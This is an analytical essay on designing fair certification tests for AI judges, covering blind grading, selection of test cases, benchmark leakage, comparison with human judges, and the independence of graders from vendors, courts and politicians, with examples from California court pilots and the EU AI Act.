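Suppose graders guess "machine" for 60 of 100 machine opinions, "human" for 25, and "don't know" for 15. The index is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. Chance would produce an index of 0, while 1 means graders identified every opinion and −1 means they were always wrong. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give rough limits of 0.2 for strict blinding and 0.3 for a more lenient standard, so 0.35 exceeds both. They advise against relying too heavily on such limits. Even if every guess were independent, an index based on 100 guesses would be uncertain by about 0.17 either way.

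That figure means little until the organisers calculate the same index for the human opinions. Some graders may simply suspect everything:

| Graders' behaviour | 100 machine opinions: guessed machine / human / don't know | 100 human opinions: guessed machine / human / don't know | Index, machine | Index, human | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They recognise the machine | 60 / 25 / 15 | 25 / 60 / 15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
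| They suspect every opinion | 60 / 25 / 15 | 60 / 25 / 15 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |

In the second row the graders have learned nothing, because they suspect the judges as often as they suspect the program. A trial of acupuncture for nerve pain shows the same pattern. All 42 patients who received the real treatment guessed that they had, an index of 1, but 19 of the 21 who received a sham version also guessed that theirs was real. The two groups' indexes add up to only 0.19.

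The sum also gives a rough estimate of how many points the program loses. If a guess sways a grader as much as a label does, the loss is half the sum multiplied by the amount a machine label lowers a mark. With the Czech label effect of 0.48 points, the program would lose about 0.17 points on the five-point scale with graders who recognise the machine, and nothing with graders who suspect everything. A private guess probably sways people less than a label does, so the real loss would be smaller.

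Good blinding is possible in at least some professional work. In an American trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues use as an example, cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations made by either AI or sonographers (ultrasound technicians). The blinding indices were 0.07 for the AI's work and 0.09 for the sonographers', and more than two-fifths of the cardiologists' answers about the source were "don't know". But a scan interpretation contains much less prose than a judicial opinion, so an AI judge would be harder to disguise.

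A grader who believes that machines write bad law may mark an opinion down, then guess that a machine wrote it because she disliked it. The index would rise even though nothing in the style revealed the author. Organisers can ask for a reason with each guess, as Russell and colleagues did, and separate clues about style from complaints about the law. They should collect the guesses after the marks, so that graders don't spend the test trying to identify the machine's opinions.

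By then it's too late to fix a leak, so organisers could run a trial beforehand with lawyers who will not sit on the panel and whose only task is to guess which opinions a machine wrote. People looking for the machine should find it more often than graders concentrating on a contract dispute, so a low index in this trial would be reassuring.

### Two experiments without blinding

In October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in a mock trial at the University of North Carolina. The fictional defendant was a Black teenager accused of robbery, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury* reports that a librarian transcribed the testimony during the trial and passed it to the chatbots. They deliberated and unanimously acquitted him. Joseph Kennedy, the professor who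 designed the trial, based it on a juvenile case he had defended, in which the judge convicted and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

Everyone at the mock trial knew the jurors were chatbots, since each had its own tall screen. In an account quoted in TaxProf Blog's *UNC Law School Hosts Mock Trial With ChatGPT, Grok, And Claude*, the UNC law professor Eric Muller describes "intense criticism" from a panel that included a law professor and a philosopher with legal training. He suspected that most of the audience came away opposed to trial by bot.

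The critics' reaction cannot show whether the chatbots judged the evidence well. Had they thought three people wrote the same deliberation, they might have praised it or found the same holes in it. The acquittal does not settle the matter either, because the real judge heard different evidence, and a script by the former defence lawyer may have favoured the defendant. A blind version would be easy to run. Three human jurors would read the same transcript and deliberate in writing, and reviewers would mark both deliberations without being told which one the chatbots wrote.

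Reviewers who know that a machine wrote an opinion can raise objections that a blind reviewer cannot. Above the Law's *Law School Runs Mock Trial Before Jury Of AI Chatbots* points out that a chatbot reading a transcript cannot observe how a witness behaves. This criticism of the procedure holds however good the written deliberation was.

The second experiment followed a trial over Texas voting laws. Law clerks and interns for the federal judge Xavier Rodriguez spent weeks summarising key testimony for his findings, according to the Bloomberg Law report excerpted in beSpacific's *Law Clerk vs. AI?*. An AI tool then did the same work. Only the human summaries were to enter the court record, and Rodriguez planned to publish how the tool compared in quality and speed.

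Rodriguez knew which summaries were the clerks' and which were the machine's, because he had arranged both, and the report describes no blinding of anyone else. He had also chosen the clerks' work for his own ruling before he compared it with the machine's. A judge who already relies on one summary may treat it as correct and count each departure from it as the tool's mistake. He could have given both summaries, unlabelled, to a colleague who had the trial transcript. Blinding matters somewhat less for a summary than for an opinion, since a reader can check a summary against the testimony, but somebody still has to decide which omissions are important.

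### What litigants will know

The main objection to blind grading is that nobody will read an AI judge's opinions blind once it is in use. Ruiz will know that a machine ordered her to pay $18,000, and she may care about that as much as about the reasoning. The objection is harder to dismiss because Volokh measures an opinion by how well it persuades. If the same text persuades less once readers know a machine wrote it, a blind score overstates how persuasive the program's opinions will be in use.

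Defenders of blinding reply that the panel's job is to measure quality, and that organisers can measure acceptance separately. The Czech documents met the legal requirements whichever label they carried, so the lower marks under the AI label gave no information about the text. A busy reader who cannot check every citation has some reason to treat the author as a clue to quality. But a certification test is meant to find out how good this author is, and graders who started from their prior opinion of machines would be deciding that before they read the text.

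People's views on using AI can be measured separately from their judgments of its writing. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked people whether the benefits of AI in legal consultation and in mediation outweighed the risks, without asking them to judge the quality of any document. Average agreement was about 3.3 out of 5 for both. Perceived fairness of AI, measured with different questions, averaged 2.92. Neither figure concerns a machine that issues binding judgments, but a court could ask the same questions of people with cases like Ruiz's.

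Organisers can also measure how knowing who wrote an opinion affects a panel's marks. After collecting all the marks, they could reveal which opinions the program wrote and ask the same graders to mark them again. *BenGER* used a similar design, in which each German legal answer received three blind reviews and one from a reviewer who was not blind. That reviewer had also written the question, so a gap between the blind and non-blind marks could come from the lack of blinding or from having written the question.

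The reply is weaker where part of a court's job is getting people to accept its decisions, as it may be when a defendant feels owed a human listener. A survey could record that belief, but a legislature would have to decide how much weight it deserves. For small contract claims, a court could use a program that passes the blind test only when the parties consent, and see how many do.

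## Choosing the test cases

A certificate can cover only the kind of case in the test. If organisers test a program on contract claims like the one over Ruiz's van, with agreed facts and a lawyer on each side, a court learns little from the result about evictions where the tenant has no lawyer and the parties dispute whether the heating worked. Volokh expects private parties to hand AI arbitrators narrow disputes early on, such as those over which documents one side must show the other before trial. A test built from those disputes would support a certificate only for them. The certificate should therefore name the type of claim, the court, and the stage at which the program takes over.

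Organisers can draw real cases at random, draw a fixed number of each type, write cases themselves, or use cases that no judge has decided yet. All four methods have faults, so a good test probably needs a mixture.

### A random draw from the docket

If organisers draw test cases at random from a court's docket, its list of cases, nobody can pick cases that suit the program, and the average result estimates how the program would do on the court's real work. But they have to choose between cases filed and cases decided, and the two lists differ greatly. Volokh cites figures showing that, in the states that report them, fewer than 0.6 percent of civil filings and 3 percent of criminal filings reach a jury trial. Judges decide some of the rest without a jury, and many others settle.

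Cases that settle differ from cases that go to trial. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives the classic explanation. Disputes about late work, for example, can be placed on a line from trivial delays on the left to disastrous ones on the right. The legal standard is a point on that line, and the customer wins if her delay lies to the right of it. Both sides know the standard, but each slightly misjudges where their own dispute lies. They go to trial if the gap between their estimates of the customer's chances, multiplied by the sum at stake, exceeds the combined extra cost to them of a trial over a settlement.

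Trials concentrate on cases close to the standard. Suppose a trial over the $18,000 refrigeration unit would cost Ruiz and Halden $4,000 more than settling. They will go to trial only if their estimates of Ruiz's chance of winning differ by more than 22 percentage points. If Ruiz places the delay exactly on the standard, she gives herself a 50 percent chance. If Halden places it one standard deviation to the left, Halden gives her 16 percent. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If Ruiz instead places the delay two standard deviations to the left and Halden places it three, they are still one standard deviation apart, but their estimates are about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, so they settle.

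Klerman and Lee report in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes under nearly all models of litigation, and that a large body of evidence confirms this. The better-known prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of trials, has only modest support. Organisers can be confident that decided cases differ from disputes in general, but less confident about how they differ.

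This does no harm if the program will take over exactly the cases that judges now decide, but an AI judge would change which cases reach a decision. If a hearing before the program cost the parties only $300 more than settling, a gap of 1.7 points would be enough for them to choose the hearing, and Ruiz would take even her hopeless case to a decision. Volokh also expects AI judges to be more predictable, which should lead more parties to settle, since those who can foresee the ruling have less to disagree about. Either way, last year's docket shows only which cases were decided before the program was in use. Organisers can compensate by adding some one-sided cases from settled files, though many of those files will contain no full briefs.

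### Rare cases and clean records

Random draws can also miss rare cases. Suppose 2 percent of a housing court's evictions involve a tenant who says the landlord is punishing her for calling an inspector. The chance that 100 random cases include none of these is about 13 percent (0.98^100). For the 83-case design from the discussion of panel size, it is about 19 percent. The organisers would need 149 cases to be 95 percent sure of getting at least one, and one case would show little about how the AI judge handles such claims.

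An average score can hide failure on rare cases even when the test includes them. A program that matched human judges on everything else but lost every comparison on retaliation would still win 49 percent of comparisons overall, above the 47 percent pass mark for that design. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on tools that predict reoffending, similarly warns that if fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time.

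A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If graders find no ruinous rulings in 100 cases, they can rule out only rates above nearly 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. A program whose true rate of ruinous rulings is p has a (1 − p)^100 chance of a clean record, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 2.95 percent. In a court with 20,000 cases a year, a rate just under that would mean almost 600 ruinous rulings. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, organisers would need about 3,000 clean cases, more than any panel is likely to read. They can find such failures with less reading by using cases built to break the program. The same arithmetic applies to the human judges, whose rate of ruinous rulings may be unknown.

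### Drawing a fixed number of each type

In a stratified draw, organisers divide the docket into types and take a set number from each, so that rare types are certain to appear. They then weight the results by each type's share of the docket. In this invented example, 100 evictions go into the test:

| Type of eviction | Share of docket | Cases in test | Program's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid rent, no defence | 88% | 40 | 52% |
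| Dispute over repairs | 10% | 30 | 50% |
| Claim of retaliation | 2% | 30 | 20% |

The program passes with a weighted win rate of 51 percent, but it would fail with the unweighted rate of 42 percent. The 20 percent figure matters most, and a random draw would probably have missed it. If three graders mark each case and agree about as much as assumed earlier, 30 cases give a margin of error of about 13 points. That is enough to detect a collapse on retaliation claims, but not to show that the program is within ten points of the judges on repairs. Certifying all three types separately to the earlier standard would take 83 cases each, or 249 in total.

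The court could instead certify the program for rent and repairs and send retaliation claims to human judges. Somebody would then have to sort the cases, and could miss a claim from a tenant without a lawyer who describes the inspector's visit but doesn't use the word "retaliation". Stratifying has a similar weakness, because a type of case that nobody thought to list has no guaranteed places in the test.

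Ideologically charged cases need a separate group. Volokh notes that most appeals involve no great ideological controversy, and that even at the US Supreme Court about half of opinions are unanimous. He suggests that a test might deliberately include charged cases alongside routine ones. Human nominees usually avoid questions about such cases, saying that an answer might commit them in advance, but fear of losing face would not stop a program from deciding differently later.

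The graders' politics would probably affect their marks on politically charged cases, making those marks hard to interpret. If the program and a human judge reached opposite results, a panel split evenly on the issue would give each about half its votes, however good the opinions were. These cases should therefore not count toward the pass mark. The organisers could instead publish the program's rulings on them, since Volokh thinks elected politicians might want to check a program's judgment even after it passes.

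### Decided cases may have leaked

Leakage means that the program was exposed to a test case, or its outcome, before the test. The clearest evidence comes from computer programming. SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies widely used to measure their models, is a set of 500 programming problems based on faults already fixed in public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5 had questioned three leading models about each problem, for up to 15 turns. For some problems, every model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's identification number. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on problems they had seen in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the test.

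That audit covered code, so it doesn't show how much AI models remember of court cases. But court opinions are often public too, and each one contains the facts, the arguments and the result. A program trained on an opinion could repeat the reasoning that persuaded an appeals court, and graders would mistake its memory for judgment. A developer's private data can cause the same problem. The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on past awards, so a test drawn from the same archive could include cases the program had already seen.

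Changing the parties' names would not help much if the program recognised the facts. Organisers could do as OpenAI did and give the program part of a file, then ask how the case ended. They could also compare its win rate on cases decided before and after its training data ends. A sharp drop on the newer cases would suggest that it was remembering the older ones. During the test they should cut off its access to the web, where it could look up the result.

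### Invented cases

A newly written case can't have leaked, and organisers can write as many rare cases as they need. They can also change one fact to see whether the ruling changes. For coding tests, OpenAI recommends privately written tasks despite their cost.

The drawback is that invented cases reflect their author's assumptions. The van dispute has one important email, an agreed set of facts and a single legal question because its author decided what mattered and left out everything else. A real file might hold forty messages and a blurred photograph, and the customer might argue about the paintwork when her best point is the date of the wedding. Finding the important email is part of a judge's work, and a file with the irrelevant material already removed doesn't test that skill.

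A test author's assumptions do more damage when the author also supplies the correct answer, as in the test cases that consumer and business groups would agree on. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 coding problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a detail of the solution that the problem did not, so they rejected working answers. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the problem never mentioned. The rate for all 500 problems is probably lower, since the engineers chose ones the model often failed. But three experts had approved every problem beforehand. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and later estimated that about 30 percent of that test's tasks were also broken. An answer key for legal disputes could likewise reject a sound ruling because the ruling relied on a different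 clause of the contract than the key did.

Organisers can make invented files more realistic by having two lawyers write the opposing papers separately and a third person add irrelevant documents. They can then mix the invented files with real ones and ask experienced court clerks to identify the invented ones. If the clerks can do this easily, the invented files are still too tidy.

### Cases nobody has decided

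Organisers could test the program on undecided cases, whose outcomes cannot have leaked to it. They would copy each file once both sides had made their final submissions, since many cases drawn earlier would settle. The program would write its opinion, the organisers would seal it, and the judge would decide the case as usual without seeing the opinion.

Hasday describes a related proposal by David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho, in which government agencies that adopt AI tools would set aside a random sample of cases for ordinary human review and compare the results. Hasday objects that this assumes the human decisions are more accurate and tests only whether the program comes close enough. A panel that grades the human and AI opinions blind avoids this assumption.

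Undecided cases arrive slowly. A court that decides 100 evictions a month, 2 percent of them involving retaliation, would need about 15 months to supply 30 such cases. Undecided cases also involve people who still have something to lose. Suppose the judge rules against Ruiz, and the panel prefers a sealed opinion in her favour. If the organisers keep it sealed until her time to appeal runs out, they withhold something that might help her, but if they release it sooner, she gets help that other losing parties do not. The organisers could explain the rule in advance and use only the cases of people who consent, but those people may not be typical litigants.

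### Which human judges to compare

Organisers should choose the human judges at random from the pool the program would replace, because judges who volunteer to write opinions for a test may be unusually confident or unusually interested in AI.

They must also decide how much time the human judges get for each opinion. Hasday discusses the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the decisions of American immigration judges. It has received nearly 30,000 appeals a year and has had at most 23 members, which is about five decisions per member per working day. In 2005 a federal appeals court reported that it had reversed the Board, wholly or partly, in 40 percent of the cases it had reviewed in the past year. If the human judges in a test of such work spend a full day on each opinion, the program is compared with better judging than litigants receive now. If they spend an hour, a pass shows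 only that the program is no worse than an overloaded board. Volokh's approach favours the one-hour limit, because the program would replace judges as they work now. But a legislature could also hire more judges, so it needs to see both comparisons.

Judges in a test may also have less information than judges in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may respond to things the data doesn't record, such as a defendant's remorse, and may be swayed by irrelevant things such as fatigue. A test on paper removes some of both kinds of influence, so judges may do better or worse on it than in a courtroom.

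Many judges now use AI, so the realistic alternative to an AI judge may be a human judge working from an AI draft. Volokh proposes a similar comparison for brief-writing software, between the program alone and the program with a human editor. Organisers could do the same with judges. If a judge who edits the program's drafts clearly beats the program alone, removing the judge would make decisions worse in a way that the ordinary Henry Test would not reveal.

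### A separate test for finding facts

Volokh's separate test for fact-finding scores contestants on accuracy, using recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth. These could be cases where conclusive evidence emerged later, or where the organisers withhold some of the evidence from the contestants. The recordings would come with documents and summaries of forensic evidence. Some witnesses would be lying, some truthful and some mistaken, and the cases would range from easy to hard. The same test could compare a program with jurors, who give no reasons and so can't take part in an opinion-writing contest.

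Cases in which the truth is known are not typical. Suppose the organisers collect 50 criminal trials that DNA evidence later resolved, and in 45 of them it cleared a defendant the jury had convicted. A program that acquitted everyone would score 90 percent. The organisers need similar numbers of guilty and innocent defendants, and should report the program's wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately.

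Volokh concedes that these cases do not fully represent factual disputes, many of which never get a certain answer. He asks why anyone should trust the program less than the judges on the unclear cases if it matches them on the clear ones. One reason to trust it less is that it might be good at spotting contradictions between testimony and documents, but bad at cases with no documents. Such cases would rarely be in the test, because the truth seldom surfaces later when there are no documents or physical traces.

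Hasday suggests using transcripts from cases that later evidence, such as DNA, confirmed or contradicted. He cites an experiment in which a language model was better than people at telling true written stories from false ones, and research suggesting that jurors who watch a defendant's demeanour often judge less accurately. Chief Justice John Roberts, by contrast, holds that much can depend on a shaking hand or a quivering voice. Organisers could test whether seeing demeanour helps by giving some judges the video and others only the transcript of the same testimony.

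### Hasday's alternative: agreement with higher courts

Hasday would not use a panel of experts. He argues that persuasion is the wrong goal, because an opinion can bring a reader closer to its view and still be wrong. That objection does not apply to Volokh's definition, under which a grader who still disagrees must mark the opinion as a failure. Hasday's stronger objection is that Americans have often disagreed about who counts as an expert, and he doubts that any panel would be generally accepted.

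Higher courts already have the authority to decide whether a judge was right. Hasday would assign cases at random to human judges and to the program, then measure how often each agrees with the higher court. He would also count how often the losing side appeals, since people are more willing to pay for an appeal when the decision looks wrong. The method suits rulings based on a written record, such as whether to dismiss a claim, but not rulings that depend on live witnesses, whom the higher court never sees. Hasday would exclude cases in which the higher court overruled a precedent that the lower judge had to follow.

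This partly replaces the graders with appellate judges, but only in cases that somebody appeals. Those cases have gone through a second round of selection, which the program's own writing may affect. In this invented example, an appeals court corrects every mistake it sees, and a tenth of people who rightly lose appeal anyway. Half of the people who wrongly lose before a human judge appeal, but only a fifth of those who wrongly lose before the program do, because its fluent opinions convince more of them to give up.

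| | Human judge | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 60 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions appealed | 30 | 20 |
| Right decisions appealed | 94 | 90 |
| Share of decisions appealed | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 24% | 18% |

The program makes more mistakes and looks better on both of Hasday's measures.

Hasday notes that appealed cases may be unrepresentative, especially when the higher court chooses which ones to hear. The US Supreme Court reviews only about 0.1 percent of federal appeals court decisions. He proposes that a higher court review a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone appeals. In the immigration system, some members of the Board would move up to a new reviewing court, programs would fill their old seats, and the new court would check random decisions by the programs and the remaining Board members. This would solve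 the problem in the table, but the court would have to review roughly 700 decisions by each group to reliably detect the difference between 60 and 100 mistakes per thousand.

Random review doesn't solve all of the graders' problems. Appellate judges often defer to the judge below on questions of fact, and they would need blinding too. Their agreement shows whether the result was acceptable, but not whether the losing party could understand the explanation. Hasday also notes that the Attorney General appoints the Board's members and could probably create the new court without Congress. The reviewers would owe their positions to the same executive branch whose lawyers argue for deportation.

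### Who holds the cases, and when to publish them

Whoever picks the test cases can often decide the result, so neither the developer nor a court eager to buy the program should pick them. The court's registrar should first fix the list of eligible cases. The developer should then hand over the final version of the program before a public lottery selects cases from the list, because otherwise the developer could adjust the program to suit the selected cases. An independent custodian should hold the files and record each case the organisers replace and why.

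The program should run on the organisers' computers. If it runs on the developer's, the developer receives every test case as soon as the program reads it.

Before the test, the organisers can publish the types of case, the number of each, the scoring weights and a few sample files. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of the whole case bank. This is a short code computed from the files, and it would change if anyone altered them. Outsiders could later check that nobody had swapped a case.

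After the verdict, critics need to see the cases, the opinions and the marks, or they can't tell whether the test was fair. But publication puts the cases where AI developers collect training data. OpenAI advises protecting test files with passwords and including marker text that lets developers filter them out, which works only if developers cooperate. It is safer to publish everything after the verdict, with litigants' names removed, and to assume those cases can't be used again. The next program would then need new ones, unless the organisers had held some back.

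## Independence from vendors, courts and politicians

A grader is independent if nobody can reward or punish her for the mark she gives. Suppose a retired judge is marking opinions on the van dispute, and the company that built the program also hires her as an arbitrator several times a year. She may mark honestly, but she isn't independent, because the company can stop hiring her.

Impartiality is separate from independence and concerns the outcome the grader wants. A tenured professor who thinks machines should never judge people is independent, since no vendor or court can cut his salary, but he will fail any program whose writing he recognises as a machine's. Graders also need competence, because even an independent and impartial one can miss that an opinion left out Ruiz's email.

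Organisers can test competence by planting errors, and they can detect some partiality by changing facts that shouldn't matter. Independence is harder to test, because a dependent grader may give the same marks as an independent one until the case that decides the result. Organisers therefore have to look at who pays the grader, who appoints her and who controls what she can see. Capture happens when evaluators come to serve the people who hold these powers over them. Insulation means the rules on pay, appointment, tenure and access that guard against capture.

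### The Learned Hand pilots

Two California courts are already evaluating an AI tool for judges without any outside panel. The tool, Learned Hand, drafts for human judges, so it isn't an AI judge, but its evaluators face the same pressures. Shlomo Klapper, a former clerk at a federal appeals court, founded the company behind it in 2024. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) gives the terms, partly from documents the newsroom obtained:

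| | Los Angeles | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Users | Six judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Main work | Research, summaries of motions, help with tentative rulings | Research memos, no tentative rulings |
| Who evaluates | The court, every quarter | The court |
| Criteria for expansion | Officials would not give details | None set |

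Learned Hand told CalMatters that it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results by May 2026. Klapper did not claim that his product was free of bias. "I'm saying we can test it and people have tested it," he said, and he called that the advantage over human judges. It is an advantage only if people outside the company can see the tests. In the press release announcing the Los Angeles contract, Learned Hand quoted him as saying that the court had put the company through "a rigorous evaluation", but the release does not describe the evaluation.

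David Slayton, the Los Angeles court's executive officer, said the tool would stay in the civil division until the court had evaluated it and found it effective there. A spokesperson later said the court holds the tool to the same standards as law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. Those standards are sensible, but outsiders don't know who grades the drafts, what they are graded against, or what score would stop the expansion.

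The spokesperson also told CalMatters that the court was testing on motions it had already decided, separately from live cases, and that it was months if not years from adopting such a tool. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know the tool is being tested on theirs. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* describes judges who had started using the software and who must review and edit each draft before they adopt it. The only reviewer is the judge who asked for the draft, although the newspaper's summary calls this an independent review.

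The contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. In criminal cases, it could cover motions to exclude evidence and requests for relief after conviction. According to a judge who attended a court luncheon in March, two judges who lead the criminal branch said the tool could one day generate tentative decisions on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences they believe were tainted by racial bias. Klapper and Slayton denied any such plan. A court spokesperson then confirmed to CalMatters that the contract permits this use, but said it had not begun. Klapper said a tool for those petitions would first need a bias evaluation and joint development with the court, and that he was more hesitant about criminal cases than about others.

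Samantha Jessner, who chairs the court's technology advisory committee, had only recently learned that the tool might be used outside the civil division. She explained that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. The limits protect judges from vendors' sales pitches, but they also meant that the people best able to recognize a good ruling had no part in negotiating what the tool could do.

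### What vendors can offer and withhold

When a vendor pays for a test, the obvious danger is that the fee will depend on the result. Volokh suggests a flat fee for tests of brief-writing software. This would remove the danger for an AI judge as well, because the graders would be paid the same whether the program passed or failed. He would also have a credible, impartial organisation run the test.

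A flat fee paid in advance doesn't remove a certifying firm's hope of being rehired, and the firm knows without being told that a pass improves its chances. Suppose the firm makes a $50,000 profit on each test, the developer needs a new test every three years, and it rehires the firm 90% of the time after a pass but 30% of the time after a fail. A pass is then worth an extra $30,000 in expected profit from the next round alone. With a developer that sells five programs, the figure is $150,000.

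Vendors also control access to their products. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, recall that Uber identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app, full of phantom cars. They don't accuse any legal AI company of doing the same, but they worry that a judge who uses a vendor's own interface has to hope it is the product everyone else gets. A vendor could also refuse to take part in an evaluation. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two big legal publishers, opted out of some efforts to compare legal AI products, according to Ho and Martin.

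Outside tests have already contradicted vendors' claims. In a peer-reviewed study that Ho co-wrote, leading AI research products for lawyers hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, although vendors had claimed that the products' design would eliminate invented authorities. His group also asked AI tools to list every federal crime in the US Code. Westlaw's AI survey tool, a Thomson Reuters product, found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121.

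Researchers can also have a stake in the results. Ho directs a Stanford laboratory that builds its own tool for searching statutes, so someone else should repeat the laboratory's comparisons with Westlaw. A second Stanford project works with the Los Angeles court on help for people in eviction cases. Stanford University (2026) says the project should produce evidence about what works, for whom and under what conditions, but the project also designs the services it will evaluate. A university stands to lose less from a bad result than a company with one product, but its researchers would still rather report that their own design succeeded.

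A vendor can also gain influence over graders by buying another vendor. Clio, which sells software to law firms, has bought Learned Hand, according to Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand*. A practising lawyer with no connection to Learned Hand would have been an acceptable grader before the sale, but she may now run her office on its owner's software. Clio acknowledges that building for courts demands a different standard, with judicial independence built in from the start. Organisers should still ask graders to declare their interests again whenever a vendor is sold.

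### What courts want from the result

A court that buys an AI judge is an impatient customer. The Los Angeles court receives about 1.2 million cases a year and has nearly 600 judicial officers, which is about 2,000 cases each, or eight per working day. At the Stanford conference that Saxena reported on, panellists described judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings. Klapper said there that federal filings had grown 346 percent since 2004 with no matching increase in judges. He sells a solution to this problem, so his figure needs checking, but many courts are clearly overloaded.

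Courts under that load can come to judge a tool by how much work it saves. Riverside's chief executive told CalMatters that the core question for now is whether the tool helps staff do their work. A research memo that arrives in four minutes can seem helpful until somebody notices that it misdescribes a precedent. Klapper had proposed starting with a common civil motion "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes", and asked the court to list the motions that caused it the most pain. A court executive replied with the motions "that want to drive us into retirement". Both sides were choosing tasks by how much work they would save. The court also suggested criminal matters with the largest paper records, including death-penalty petitions, where a mistake would do the most harm.

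A court will find it harder to reject a program once it has paid for it, trained its staff and left research posts unfilled, because a failing mark would cost it money and leave it with fewer people to do the work. The evaluators would also be the officials who signed the contract. A $10,000 pilot is easier to abandon than a $314,000 one, which is a reason to keep the first contract small.

The court may also hear more about mistakes that hurt people with lawyers. Lawyers represented almost 92 percent of the landlords in the county's 2023 eviction cases but only about 14 percent of the tenants, according to Stanford University. A program might make 30 mistakes against landlords and 30 against tenants. If lawyers objected to 80 percent of the mistakes that hurt their clients, and people without lawyers objected to 10 percent, the court would receive about 22 objections from landlords and 6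 from tenants at those rates of representation. If it judged the program by these objections, it would wrongly conclude that the program favoured tenants, and might adjust it to favour landlords.

Overwork also makes the evidence for what Volokh calls the AI Promotion less reliable, since he would promote a drafting program partly because judges almost never needed to revise its drafts. Two Los Angeles judges, speaking anonymously, and the county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, warned that a tentative ruling becomes a reference point for the judge who reads it. A judge with eight cases a day has a further reason to leave the draft alone. A low rate of revision might therefore mean that the drafts were good, that the judges had been swayed by them, or that the judges had no time to revise them. To tell these explanations apart, a court could have some judges decide the same motions without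 seeing a draft, then have a panel compare the results blind.

### Politicians and the choice of graders

Politicians can control a panel without putting pressure on any grader. A governor who wants judges to read tenants' rights narrowly only has to appoint graders who already read them that way, give them secure terms and leave them alone. Each grader would be independent by the definition above, since nobody could punish her for a mark, but the governor would have settled the result by choosing her. The fixed salaries and secure terms that protect her freedom would also protect his choice.

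Governments are also parties to many cases. The state prosecutes crimes, defends its agencies and pays for the courts, so a program that rules for it slightly more often saves it money both as a litigant and as the funder of the courts. A legislature can punish an evaluating body that annoys it by cutting the body's budget, even if the graders' salaries stay the same.

### Vendors and providers that check themselves

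The EU AI Act (2024) lists as high-risk any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. It treats similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, the same way. A tool that drafts rulings for judges would normally count as high-risk.

The EU AI Act sets requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight for high-risk court tools, but it does not require an outside examiner. Under Article 43(2), the provider follows the Annex VI procedure, called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality-management system complies, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that the design process and later monitoring match that documentation. It then declares that the system conforms. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and the Act lets the European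 Commission extend that requirement to court tools later. A provider may also decide that its tool is not high-risk because it performs only a preparatory task, provided it documents its reasoning.

These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment moved the date for this class of system to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The argument for self-assessment is that few outside bodies know how to test such systems, and that regulators can still inspect them and fine providers afterwards. Self-assessment may be tolerable for a drafting tool if a judge checks its output carefully. But if a program decided cases alone, only its maker would have assessed it before it was used.

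Nobody outside the American Arbitration Association appears to have checked its AI arbitrator before the launch either. The arbitrators and construction lawyers who helped refine it were helping to build the product at the association's invitation. But the association has a reputation to protect, which gives it some reason to be careful.

*AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* (Arnold, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Clio had hired the American Arbitration Association's president and chief executive, a former chief justice of Michigan, as its general manager for the judiciary. Michigan's Supreme Court uses Learned Hand, but began using it after she left. Nothing in the report suggests that she acted improperly in either post. Few people have run both courts and dispute-resolution bodies, and her move shows how readily companies that sell to courts will hire them. A retired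 judge who certifies a program this year can expect similar offers.

### The Gujarat experiment

How much does it matter who pays an inspector? The best evidence comes from factory smoke. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. They left about half under the usual system. For the others, they changed the auditors' working conditions:

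- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same chimneys again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the re-measured ones.

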